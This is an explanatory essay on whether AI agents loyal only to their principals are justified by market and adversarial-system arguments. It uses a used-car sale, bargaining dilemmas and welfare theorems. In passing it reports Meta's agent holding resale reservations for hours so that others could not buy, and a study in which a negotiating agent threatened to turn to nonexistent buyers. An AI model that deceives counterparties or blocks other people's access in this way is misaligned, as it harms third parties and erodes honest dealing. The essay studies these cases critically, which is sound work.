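# Invisible-hand and adversarial-system defenses of AI agents loyal only to their principals

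## What do the two defenses claim?

An AI agent is a computer program that runs on a large language model and carries out tasks with little supervision, such as reading and writing messages, operating websites, spending money and bargaining. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A loyal agent gives weight only to its principal's interests, within whatever rules bind it (philosophers would call it a partial agent). Critics object that such an agent will harm everyone it does not serve. Two well-known replies to this objection are much older than computers. According to the invisible-hand defense, loyal agents who trade under market rules produce outcomes that are good for everyone, though none of them aims to. The adversarial-system defense holds that loyal advocates on opposite sides lead a neutral judge to true and just decisions.

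Suppose the owner of a used car would sell it for anything above $12,000, a buyer would pay up to $14,000, and each has an agent negotiate. Any price in between leaves both people better off than no sale, but within that range every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. If the agents are loyal, the owner's aims for $14,000 and the buyer's for $12,000.

Much of this is already on the market. In September, Meta (2026) introduced Muse, a personal agent that fills in forms, negotiates and pays, but checks with its user before buying anything. Meta's list of uses includes "selling a car for more". OpenAI followed at the end of the month with Dots, which TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer. Both can access a user's email, logins and calendar, according to Parvez (2026) in *OpenAI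 Dot vs. Meta Muse*. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reported that Muse topped the App Store within weeks. Both agents had launched in Britain by early December, according to The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026).

Sellers use agents too, though they don't always honor the agents' offers. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes a car dealer who withdrew his own chatbot's offer because it was too good. Two agents negotiating the price of a car with each other is still largely a forecast. Yossi Levi, who founded the trade outlet Car Dealership Guy, predicts that it will happen by 2029 (Cerca News, *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other*, 2026). It already happens in the laboratory. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're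 Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models, and one of their seven games was the sale of a used car.

### The objection

An impartial standard is a test of outcomes that counts everyone's interests equally, and a loyal agent does not apply it. Suppose the owner's agent finds in the service records that the car's cooling system leaks, a fault that costs $300 to fix now and $2,500 once the engine has overheated. The rules let a private seller keep quiet, and the buyer's agent does not ask. Silence saves the owner a $300 cut in the price, so a loyal agent stays silent. By an impartial standard the silence is clearly bad, because the owner gains $300 and the buyer loses $2,500.

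Something similar has already happened with real goods. The RealReal, an online shop for second-hand luxury items, lets a shopper reserve a piece for 20 minutes. In a test by The Verge, summarised in Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026), Meta's AI agent Muse kept renewing its reservations on ten one-of-a-kind items for hours, which stopped anyone else from buying them, and bought none itself. Some businesses expect many such agents. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use them.

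The complaint against partiality is old. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988) retells a case from William Godwin, who in 1793 imagined a burning house with time to rescue either a great public benefactor or one's own mother. Godwin chose the benefactor and asked, "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'". Few readers have accepted his conclusion. But an AI agent has no family, so whatever excuses a son who saves his mother does not obviously excuse an agent that favors its principal in a purchase.

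It also doesn't help much that the agent works selflessly for someone else. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Arthur Applbaum (2000) imagines two countries. In Badland, people pursue their own advantage and will manipulate, deceive and pollute wherever no penalty deters them. People in Roland have the same interests, but each person has a trustee who has pledged to advance them, and each is also a trustee for someone else. They have the same conflicts and inflict the same harms as people in Badland, yet they pride themselves on their virtue because they are doing their duty to a client. A society in which everyone acts through a loyal AI agent would be like Roland, with the AI agents as trustees.

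### How loyal agents can fail their own principals

The objection so far concerns outsiders, but loyalty can also fail the people it is meant to serve. This argument comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some theories about what to do, such as "look after your own child" and "serve your own principal", give different people different aims. Parfit calls such a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it.

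The car sale can serve as an example, with invented figures. An agent can bargain openly, stating its principal's true limit and offering to split the difference, or bargain hard, bluffing about the limit and refusing to move. Two open agents settle at $13,000. A hard agent facing an open one gets a price of $13,700 if it represents the seller, or $12,300 if it represents the buyer. When both bargain hard, half the sales fall through and the rest close at $13,000. The cells show each principal's expected gain compared with no sale.

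| | Buyer's agent bargains openly | Buyer's agent bargains hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent bargains openly** | Seller $1,000, buyer $1,000 | Seller $300, buyer $1,700 |
| **Seller's agent bargains hard** | Seller $1,700, buyer $300 | Seller $500, buyer $500 |

If the buyer's agent bargains openly, the seller's agent earns its principal $1,700 by bargaining hard and $1,000 by bargaining openly. If the buyer's agent bargains hard, the seller's agent earns $500 by bargaining hard and $300 by bargaining openly. The seller's agent therefore does better for its principal by bargaining hard whatever the other does, and the same holds for the buyer's agent. So both bargain hard, and although neither agent has betrayed anyone, each principal expects $500 instead of the $1,000 they could have had if both agents had bargained openly.

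This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would serve less time if both kept silent. Parfit has the suspects' lawyers choose instead. If each lawyer gives priority to his own client, both clients fare worse than if neither had. Parfit attributes the problem to the giving of priority: "It makes no difference whether this is given to oneself or ..." Loyalty may even be harder to defend than selfishness, because a theory of self-interest is advice for one person at a time and isn't meant to work for a group, whereas a morality of special duties is presumably meant for everyone to follow. Robert Merrihew Adams (1989), summarising Parfit's comparison of self-interest, consequentialism and common-sense morality, reports that only common-sense morality fails in its own terms.

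*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) provides a real-world payoff table, drawn from 814 disputes over the pay of public-sector workers, mainly police, in New Jersey. Each side proposed a wage increase and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. Employers won 41 percent of cases when neither side had a lawyer, 71 percent when only the employer had one and 19 percent when only the union did. When both had lawyers, employers won 45 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from 41. Both sides therefore paid fees for about the same result they would have had without lawyers, and over the years the use of lawyers became nearly universal. Lawyers were not assigned at random, so some of the gap may reflect which cases attracted them. The study also found signs that in the early years lawyers did some good by moderating their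 clients' demands.

Parfit thought true two-person dilemmas of this kind were rare, because one party's choice usually affects what the other does, then or later. An AI agent that will meet the same counterpart next week, for example, has a reason to be open today. Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin have suggested that hired agents can also help, since clients who do not trust each other may each pick a lawyer with a reputation for cooperation. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* reports experiments on this idea. But these solutions fail when there are many parties, because no one's restraint will change what thousands of strangers do. Parfit's examples include fishermen who overfish to feed their own children and end up with less food for all of them. Similarly, if every shopper's agent reserved ten items at The RealReal for hours to keep its principal's options open, hardly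 anyone could buy anything.

Parfit sorts the remedies into political ones, which change the situation by making the selfish choice impossible or costly, and psychological ones, which change the people. The two defenses rely on political remedies. They would leave the agents loyal and get the institution right, while rival proposals would change the agents. Changing the agents deserves more attention here than changing people does in Parfit's own cases, because a company can retrain a model far more easily than anyone can reform a nation of fishermen.

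### Partial duties on impartial grounds

Someone who accepts the impartial standard can still defend loyalty by applying the standard to whole arrangements of duties and motives instead of to single acts. Philosophers call this indirect justification, and Parfit gives the general case for it. Consequentialism holds that the one ultimate moral aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible. Parfit thinks outcomes would probably be worse if everyone were always disposed to do whatever would produce the best outcome. For example, they might be worse if parents had no special love for their own children. A consequentialist should then want people to have the motives that lead to better outcomes, even knowing that these motives will sometimes lead to acts that are wrong by consequentialist standards. Parfit calls such acts "blameless wrongdoing".

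Goodin's version fits agents best. On his assigned-responsibility model, special duties are only "distributed general duties". Everyone has duties to everyone, and a community assigns them to particular people because more of them get done that way. For example, when a swimmer is in trouble off a crowded beach, all the bathers have a duty to help, but if they all plunge in they will obstruct each other and several may drown. The community therefore appoints a lifeguard, and the general duty of rescue becomes hers in particular. Similarly, hospital patients do better with a doctor each than with a small fraction of every doctor's time, and a defendant does better with one lawyer throughout than with a new one at each court date.

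Goodin gives several reasons why division helps. Specialists do better work, nobody can absorb the details of many cases at once, and some processes, such as the adversarial legal system, presuppose that each person has an advocate. The second reason applies most directly to AI agents. The buyer's agent can look up her budget, her commute and the size of her garage, but it knows little about the seller beyond what the seller's agent chooses to reveal. If it tried to weigh both people's interests equally, it would have to guess at the seller's, and a clever counterpart could influence that guess.

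A duty with this origin gets all its moral force from the general duties behind it, and they can override it, at least at the margins. For example, if a lifeguard proves incompetent, the community should appoint another, though not in the middle of a rescue.

Goodin also argues that states may press the claims of their own citizens only on the presumption that everyone has been given a protector. If someone has no protector, or has one that is unwilling or unable to do the job, responsibility for that person falls back on all the others together, and it becomes wrong to press one's own side's claims hard at his expense. Assignments should then be revised by giving a weak protector more resources or replacing it with a better one. Goodin applies the same condition to attorneys, who may fight as hard as they can for a client if and only if everyone has legal representation. Shoppers who came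 to The RealReal without an agent of their own had no one to renew a reservation for them. Protectors also vary in price. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026).

### The argument in four steps

Applbaum observes that lawyers, traders, lobbyists and campaign managers defend themselves in much the same way. Each may attend to a narrow set of aims, they argue, because the institution as a whole brings the neglected ones back into account and settles into a favourable equilibrium. For AI agents the argument runs as follows:

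1. Under certain conditions, the institution turns the rival efforts of loyal agents into outcomes that are good by an impartial standard.
2. Those conditions hold where the agents in question operate.
3. No feasible alternative does better, including one in which the agents are more impartial.
4. Therefore these agents may be loyal to their principals within the institution's rules.

The first premise is theoretical. For markets, its best support is the first welfare theorem of economics, a proof that competitive trade under stated assumptions reaches an outcome where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The second premise is empirical, so a defender has to show that it holds in each setting, such as the market for used cars or luxury handbags, even after establishing the first.

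People tend to forget the third premise. An institution might turn loyalty into tolerable results and still do less well than one whose agents volunteered the news about the leaking cooling system. Applbaum distinguishes three strengths of claim. The strongest is that it is better for all actors to narrow their aims than for all to consider everything. A more modest, conditional claim is that if some actors are partisan, it is best that all are, though it might be better still if none were. The weakest is that the institution neutralises the bad effects of partisanship. The conditional claim appeals to a buyer whose dealer already uses an agent, since an open agent facing a hard one puts its principal in the $300 cell of the table. But it would not justify the company that supplied the first hard agent.

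Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not automatically follow. Applbaum points out that it may be good for public debate that people hold conflicting beliefs, but that this gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one. The legal philosopher David Luban bases a critique of lawyers' ethics on the related idea that the goodness of an institution does not by itself excuse the harmful acts done within it. The four steps are best read as an argument for a presumption of loyalty that may be overridden in particular cases.

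### A market is not a trial

The two defenses share a form, but the institutions behind them work differently, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A sale ordinarily leaves both parties better off, or one of them would have refused it. No one presides over the market, and competition from other sellers restrains a greedy one. In the ideal case no single trader matters; Applbaum stresses that the invisible hand makes actors interchangeable and leaves them no room for discretion. In a trial, one side wins what the other loses, and the defendant cannot switch to another prosecutor. Each advocate is restrained by an opponent who contradicts them and a judge who decides the case. Individual effort matters a great deal here, because the two advocates are supposed to balance each other and cannot do so if one of them shirks.

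Much negotiation between AI agents resembles neither a competitive market nor a courtroom. The games that Pan and colleagues ran have two agents, no judge and no rival traders, and both principals get nothing if time runs out without agreement. In one game, an agent threatened to turn to other prospective buyers, though the game contained none. The other side could not call another dealer, as it could in a busy market, or demand evidence, as it could in a courtroom. Pan and colleagues used a language model to identify this sort of misconduct in the transcripts and found that it was uncorrelated with payouts, so such bluffs did not generally help the agent's principal.

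A real used-car sale lies somewhere in between. The buyer can usually consider other cars and can pay a mechanic to inspect this one, so she has some of the protection a market offers and a little of what a court offers. How well she is protected depends on how many comparable cars are for sale nearby and whether her agent asks about the cooling system.

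## When does trade between loyal agents benefit everyone?

The phrase behind the invisible-hand defense comes from a chapter on import restrictions in Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith argues that a merchant who can earn about the same profit at home or abroad will keep his capital at home, where he can watch it and knows the law if someone cheats him. He will also invest it where the product is worth most, because his profit depends on that. A nation's revenue is the total value of what it produces, so a merchant who wants only safety and profit helps to make that revenue as large as possible. Smith writes that he is "led by an invisible hand to promote an end" that he never intended.

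Smith's invisible-hand claim concerns only the size of the national income, not who receives it. He writes that a self-interested merchant "frequently" serves the public, and he allows exceptions. He approves of the laws that reserved much of British trade for British ships, because he thinks defence matters more than wealth. He also thinks governments may have to lift trade barriers slowly where sudden competition would put thousands out of work. He complains that manufacturers intimidate Parliament into protecting their monopolies. These manufacturers act from the same self-interest as the merchant. Likewise, a loyal agent has as much reason to seek rules that favour its principal as to find a good bargain under the existing ones.

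Smith thought that each person could judge the best use of his capital better than any statesman. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, based his case against central planning on a similar idea. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machine stands idle this week or which ship has room for more cargo. No planner can collect it all in time, but prices let people act on it. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin dries up or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise without needing to know which of the two happened.

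Hayek's argument favours loyal agents for much the same reason Goodin gave for dividing up general duties. A buyer's agent that knows its principal's needs and the going prices can do its part without knowing anything about the other people who want the same goods. Hayek thought adjustment was probably never perfect, and he was comparing markets with a planner who lacks the facts. A company that runs agents for millions of users, with access to their email and calendars, would have more of the facts than any planner Hayek had in mind, though it still wouldn't know what people have never written down. Prices also carry less information when goods have no common price, as with a used car whose history only the owner knows.

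### The first welfare theorem

According to the first welfare theorem, a modern and more exact version of Smith's claim, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if certain conditions hold. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford and supply equals demand for every good. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) reuses the theorem's proof for economies with AI agents.

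The argument is simplest without production, when people only exchange existing goods. Let p be the list of prices and xᵢ the bundle that person i has in equilibrium, which costs p·xᵢ. Suppose the same goods could be divided differently, with each person i getting a bundle yᵢ, so that nobody is worse off and at least one person, k, is better off.

1. Person k prefers yₖ to xₖ but did not buy it, so it must have been too expensive: p·yₖ > p·xₖ.
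2. Everyone else likes yᵢ at least as much as xᵢ. If yᵢ were cheaper, person i could have bought it, spent the change on a little more of something, and ended up better off than with xᵢ. So yᵢ is not cheaper: p·yᵢ ≥ p·xᵢ.
3. Adding these up over everyone gives Σ p·yᵢ > Σ p·xᵢ.
4. But both sides of this inequality are the value of the same goods at the same prices, so they must be equal. This is a contradiction, and no such division exists.

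Adding firms complicates only the last step of the argument. In equilibrium, firms already make whatever is most profitable at the going prices, so no other feasible output could be worth more at those prices.

Loyalty matters at steps 1 and 2, which assume that each person has the best bundle they could afford. If AI agents do the shopping, they must choose what is best for their principals. The proof would fail if an agent passed over its principal's favourite option, whether from incompetence or from kindness to another seller. The theorem covers only markets that are already in equilibrium and does not show how traders would find the right prices.

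### The conditions

The proof relies on four conditions that real markets often fail to meet.

Everyone must be a price-taker, meaning that they are too small to affect prices and so treat them as given. In the proof, each buyer compares bundles at fixed prices. A seller who owns the only suitable car in town can hold out for more, and may lose a sale that would have benefited both sides. Sellers' agents also violate this condition if they learn to keep prices high together.

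Markets must be complete, meaning that everything people care about has a price, including goods delivered later and insurance against particular events. A used-car buyer, for instance, would need to be able to insure against the engine overheating. The RealReal's 20-minute reservations had no price, so Meta's agent had no reason to use them sparingly.

The proof assumes there are no externalities, so each person's satisfaction depends only on their own bundle of goods. If a neighbour's car fills the street with fumes, people breathe them without having agreed to, and the price of the car does not reflect the harm.

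Finally, traders need adequate information about what they are buying. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars, is the classic account of what happens without it. Suppose half the used cars on sale are sound. A sound car is worth $14,000 to a buyer and $12,000 to its owner, and a bad one is worth $8,000 to a buyer and $7,000 to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $11,000. Owners of sound cars refuse, buyers work out that only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $8,000 or less. Each sale of a sound car would have created $2,000 of value, but none takes place, even though every agent is loyal and nobody has lied.

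Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that small departures from these conditions generally do harm that a government could repair. When information is imperfect and markets are incomplete, as they are nearly everywhere, even a government that knows no more than the traders could usually use taxes and subsidies to make some people better off and nobody worse off.

### An example with four buyers

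Four people each want one copy of an item and value it at $10, $8, $6 and $4. Four sellers each have one copy, and their costs are $3, $5, $7 and $9. At any price between $6 and $7, such as $6.50, only the two buyers with the highest values want to buy and only the two sellers with the lowest costs want to sell, so supply equals demand. At $5.50, three buyers would compete for two items, and at $7.50, three sellers would compete for two buyers. The two items sold are worth $18 to their buyers and cost the sellers $8, so trade creates $10 of value.

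Voluntary trade does not guarantee this. If the eight people met in pairs and haggled, each set of deals in the table could leave everyone who traded better off than before.

| Deals (buyer's value and seller's cost) | Number of trades | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $3, $8 and $5 | 2 | $10 |
| $10 and $7, $8 and $5, $6 and $3 | 3 | $9 |
| $10 and $9, $8 and $7, $6 and $5, $4 and $3 | 4 | $4 |

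The outcome with three trades is not Pareto efficient, because the buyer who values an item at $6 now has one and the seller who values an item at $7 has given one up. If the seller bought the buyer's item for $6.50, both would gain 50 cents and the total would rise to $10. With a common price of $6.50, neither would have traded.

### What Pareto efficiency leaves out

At a price of $6, the buyers gain $6 in total and the sellers gain $4. At $7, the buyers gain $4 and the sellers gain $6. Both outcomes are efficient, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. If the sellers' agents could infer each buyer's limit and charge exactly that, $10 and $8, the buyers would gain nothing and the outcome would still be Pareto efficient. An economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient too, since any change would make that person worse off.

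The values in the example are the most that each person would pay, which depends partly on how much money they have. The person who would pay only $4 may need the item more than anyone else. Pareto efficiency does not account for that need, which an impartial standard would count. Not everyone benefits, either, because the buyers at $6 and $4 and the sellers at $7 and $9 do not trade.

Economists often reply with the second welfare theorem. Under some further assumptions, a society can reach any Pareto efficient outcome through competitive markets if it first redistributes wealth in the right way. In practice, governments redistribute mainly by taxing what people earn and buy, which changes how much they work and trade, so the outcome may not be fully efficient. Someone who uses this theorem to defend loyal agents needs a fair tax system as well as a competitive market.

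### How much depends on the traders?

The welfare theorem assumes that traders choose perfectly. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) instead simulated markets with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that made random offers. The programs traded in a continuous double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asks, and they trade whenever a bid meets an ask. Under a budget rule, no buyer could bid more than the item was worth to it, and no seller could ask less than its cost. These markets captured close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder compared them with markets of random traders who were free to make losses, and concluded that the high efficiency came mainly from the discipline the market imposed.

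The four-buyer example shows why the budget rule helps. Without the rule, all four items might be sold. The total gain would then be $4 whoever traded with whom, because the items are worth $28 to the buyers and cost the sellers $24. With the rule, the buyer at $4 can trade only with the seller at $3. The buyer at $10 can bid more than any other buyer, and the seller at $3 can ask less than any other seller, so these two tend to trade early. Once the buyers at $10 and $8 and the sellers at $3 and $5 have traded, none of the remaining buyers and sellers can make a deal.

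Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, still held that the gains from trade seem to come from the rules and structure of markets. This supports the first premise of the defense, that the institution turns rival efforts into good outcomes. It gives less support to the conclusion that agents may be loyal. Random traders are loyal to nobody, beyond avoiding losses, so their success gives no reason to think a good market needs loyal agents. More considerate agents might do equally well in the same auction.

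Later work also narrowed the result. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* describes a replication that traced the result to an unnoticed detail of the original auction, in which every sale cancelled all outstanding offers and traders had to make new ones. When *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* dropped this feature, the budget rule was no longer enough to make the auction efficient, and traders that learned did much better than random ones. The continuous double auction still outperformed other sequential ways of trading.

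Even rules that should be irrelevant can matter. In laboratory experiments, price limits change outcomes even when they still allow trade at the equilibrium price. A ban on prices above $8 would be such a limit in the four-buyer example, where the equilibrium price is at most $7. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, reproduced many but not all of these effects with random traders. Designers of marketplaces for AI agents therefore have to test the details, because theory alone will miss some of them.

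### Two agents and one item

When two agents haggle over a single car, there is no auction and neither is a price-taker, so the welfare theorem does not apply. An agent can gain more by bluffing in this setting than it could as a price-taker.

Suppose the four buyers and four sellers report their limits to an auctioneer, who sets the price in the middle of the range where supply equals demand. If everyone is honest, the price is $6.50. The $8 buyer's agent could claim a limit of $6.20, which would narrow the range to between $6 and $6.20 and lower the price to $6.10. But if it claimed less than $6, the $6 buyer would get the item instead, so competition limits the gain from bluffing to 50 cents. Now suppose the $8 buyer and the $5 seller are alone and set the price halfway between their stated limits. The honest price is again $6.50, but the buyer's agent could lower it to $5.05 by claiming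 a limit of $5.10, because no rival buyer would take the item. If the seller's agent bluffs as well, the two may fail to agree.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) modeled a buyer and a seller who each know their own value for an item but not the other's. They proved that if the ranges of possible values overlap and either party may walk away, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy.

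The reason is that traders will reveal their values honestly only if they gain enough by doing so. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a procedure produced a sale whenever the buyer's value v exceeded the seller's. A buyer with value v would then trade with probability v. She could pretend that her value was slightly lower, so to keep her honest, the procedure must let her expected gain rise with v at a rate equal to her chance of trading. That gives her at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also receive at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but the trades create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the rest.

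Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this case produces a sale whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Splitting the difference achieves this when each side's bluff is the best response to the other's. If the range is instead $0 to $1,000, a seller whose limit is $300 will ask for $450, and a buyer whose limit is $500 will offer about $417. They make no deal, although any price between $300 and $500 would have suited both. Overall, 7 in 16 of the sales that would benefit both sides fall through. Because these are the least valuable ones, the parties still capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent.

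Truthful agents would capture all of them. On the same assumptions, if the two sides split the difference, the principals' average gains per meeting are as follows.

| | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents truthful | $83 | $83 | $167 |
| Buyer's agent bluffs, seller's agent truthful | $111 | $37 | $148 |
| Both agents bluff | $70 | $70 | $141 |

A buyer with a truthful agent gains by switching to one that bluffs, and so does a seller. Once both have switched, neither gains by switching back alone. The open and hard bargainers faced the same dilemma, but here the figures come from a model.

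The third premise of the defense, that no feasible alternative does better, looks doubtful here, because two truthful agents would do better than two loyal ones, and a company could presumably train a model never to misstate its principal's limit. But a principal who stood to gain from a bluff could give the honest agent a false limit, which the agent would pass on in good faith. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result covers this case, because it holds for any procedure in which the parties decide what to reveal. An agent might avoid this problem by working out the real limit from its principal's email and bank records and disclosing that. Few people would want such an agent unless they could be sure the other side had one too.

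The theorem still allows simpler remedies. If the price is fixed at $500 and the parties can only take it or leave it, no agent gains by bluffing, and in the same model the parties capture 75 percent of the possible gains. More generally, McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price can capture at least half the gains when the median buyer values the item more than the median seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assumed that a person's value for the item does not depend on how much money they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped this assumption and found cases in which two parties can trade efficiently. Their argument requires a good that people want more of as they get richer, so it seems more likely to help with a house than with a phone charger.

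The most promising remedy is a larger market, because the loss from private information shrinks towards zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* credits this result to a 1985 paper by Robert Wilson and to later work by many others.

### The theorem with AI agents in it

In the classical theorem, the person who chooses is also the person who benefits. Perrier's version separates the two. An AI delegate chooses for a principal according to its own objective U, which may differ from the principal's welfare W, and Perrier calls the difference D = U − W the divergence. An equilibrium in such an economy is efficient under seven conditions. Some are familiar, such as price-taking and the assumption that people always want a little more of something. Five others deal with problems that AI agents create or make worse:

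- People have settled whose welfare counts before trading starts, including whether any AI system's does.
- Any right that affects someone's welfare has a price, or the rules assign or protect it.
- Each agent's objective matches its principal's welfare, or some correction brings the agent's choices into line with what the principal would have chosen.
- Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences unless they pay compensation or the rules govern the practice.
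- Prices reflect where goods come from, how good they are, who is liable for them and whether the AI systems involved are aligned.

The requirement about agents' objectives nearly assumes what a defender wants to prove. If some correction makes every agent choose as its principal would have, the old proof works because the agents make no difference. Perrier suggests achieving this through liability, audits and disclosure of how developers train their models, but the theorem does not show that these would work. The theorem is more useful as a checklist of conditions. If one fails, the equilibrium might still be efficient, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

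Perrier also derives a limit on how much a principal can lose by using an unfaithful agent. If the agent never misjudges an option's worth to its principal by more than some amount d, its choice leaves her at most 2d worse off than the best option would. In the worst case, it overrates the option it picks by d and underrates the best one by d. Suppose d is $50, and a buyer would gain $1,000 from one car and $910 from another. The agent might score them at $950 and $960, pick the second and cost her $90. A nearly faithful agent is therefore nearly as good for its principal as a faithful one when prices are taken as given, but the bound does not limit harm to anyone else.

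Some of Perrier's other examples concern markets in which every agent is faithful. A firm might sell a cheap service while manipulating its customers' tastes, and no price would reflect what the customers lose. AI-generated certificates might also make fakes look as trustworthy as authentic goods, so that both sell at the same price and the lemons problem returns. Second-hand luxury handbags seem an obvious candidate. Perrier's theorem, like the classical one, requires price-taking, so neither covers two agents haggling over a car.

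### Cheaper deals and the second best

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make the optimistic case in *The Coasean Singularity*. They start from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that transaction costs explain much of how economies are organised. These are the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep them. AI agents could do all of this cheaply. An agent could ask every dealer in a region for a quote and check a used car's records for discrepancies, which would help buyers who can't judge the car's quality themselves. Someone who buys a house once a decade could use an agent informed by millions of sales. Agents should also be harder to exploit than people, many of whom choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. If agents steer demand towards better products, firms have more reason to make them.

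Cheap agents could also make new kinds of markets practical. For example, a procedure called deferred acceptance can match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches, but it needs long lists of preferences that few people would bother to write. In a study described by Shahidi and colleagues, crowd workers explained in their own words which tasks they liked. A language model then ranked a large set of tasks for them, more accurately than people ranked smaller sets for themselves.

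Making haggling easier would not remove the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, because haggling already takes no time or effort in their model. Making search easier might remove it. A buyer whose agent can reach fifty sellers of similar cars faces something close to a market price, so a bluff by any one seller matters little to her.

Many economists predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers by making prices easy to compare. The differences largely persisted, partly because sellers found ways to make comparison harder, and Shahidi and colleagues think that shopping by AI agents may go the same way. They also warn that cheap agents can congest a market. Applying for jobs has become so easy that many firms report several times as many applications as in earlier years.

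Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the general explanation, the theory of the second best, in 1956. If one condition for efficiency fails and cannot be fixed, meeting more of the other conditions may not improve the outcome and can make it worse. The best attainable outcome may require violating some of them.

In a hypothetical example, a firm has plenty of openings, so job applicants do not compete with each other, and it spends $20 worth of time reading each application. Two well-suited people would each gain $100 on average from applying, and fifteen poorly suited people would each gain $5. If an application takes $10 worth of effort, only the two well-suited people apply, and the total gain is 2 × ($100 − $10 − $20) = $140. If AI agents reduce the effort to nothing, a loyal agent applies even when its principal stands to gain only $5, so all seventeen apply. The two good applications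 create $160 and the other fifteen lose $225, so the group as a whole is $65 worse off than if nobody had applied. The effort of applying was a waste in itself, but it also kept out applications that cost the firm more than the applicants gained.

If the firm charged $20 per application, the fifteen would stay away, the two would still apply, and the total gain would be $160, more than before the agents arrived. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for or otherwise limiting the posts, listings and messages that agents can produce in bulk.

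## When does partisan advocacy lead to just verdicts?

The classic statement of the adversarial-system defense is a 1958 report that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall wrote for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the country's law schools. They argued that a judge who investigates alone tends to make up her mind too early. She needs a provisional theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant, but once she has one, she pays less attention to whatever contradicts it. In a passage quoted in Monroe Freedman's *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, they attributed this to a "natural human tendency to judge too swiftly", which need not come from prejudice or laziness. Two advocates keep the question open, because the judge hears the best case for each answer before she decides.

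Suppose the used car's engine overheats, and the buyer asks the online marketplace where she found the car to make the seller pay the $2,500 repair bill. The marketplace's arbitrator reads in the file that she drove for an hour with a warning light on. Working alone, he may decide that her careless driving caused the damage and only skim the service records, which show that the cooling system was already leaking. An agent for the buyer would point him to those records.

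Freedman, a committed defender of the adversary system, adds that two opposed partisans should find all the relevant facts between them, because each has a reason to look for everything that helps her own side. The main alternative is the inquisitorial system of continental Europe, in which the judge directs the search for facts and the lawyers do little. Its supporters, such as Peter Brett, say that a judge can pursue evidence that neither party wants to bring up. Freedman replies that the judge can just as easily ignore it. He cites a 1977 study of France, Italy and Germany, which found that trial judges relied heavily on files compiled by the police. He also quotes Boštjan Zupančič, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana and thought that nobody could presume innocence after opening a file that held only a police report and a prosecutor's request. Both accounts are decades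 old, and Freedman chose them to support his argument.

### Truth and rights

These arguments are about finding the truth, so they fail if another procedure finds it more often. A separate argument is that anyone facing the power of the state has a right to someone on their side, guilty or not. Freedman describes a treason trial in communist Bulgaria where the defense lawyer told the court that he had to help the prosecution find the objective truth. The lawyer ridiculed his client's defense, and the state executed the client but later declared that he had been wrongly convicted.

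In that trial the court violated the man's rights and got the facts wrong, but the two arguments can also conflict. American courts exclude some reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, which protects rights but makes the truth harder to establish. Even then, a stubborn defense can improve later investigations. Freedman mentions a community where defense lawyers won four acquittals in drug cases that rested on a single officer's word. The police then began to back up their testimony with hidden transmitters and marked money.

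According to *Can a Good Lawyer Be a Bad Person?* (Gillers, 1986), David Luban held that the adversary system finds the truth about as well as any rival, and that the main reason to keep it is the trouble of replacing it. He thought it was strongly justified in criminal cases, where it limits the state's power over its citizens, but only weakly justified in civil cases.

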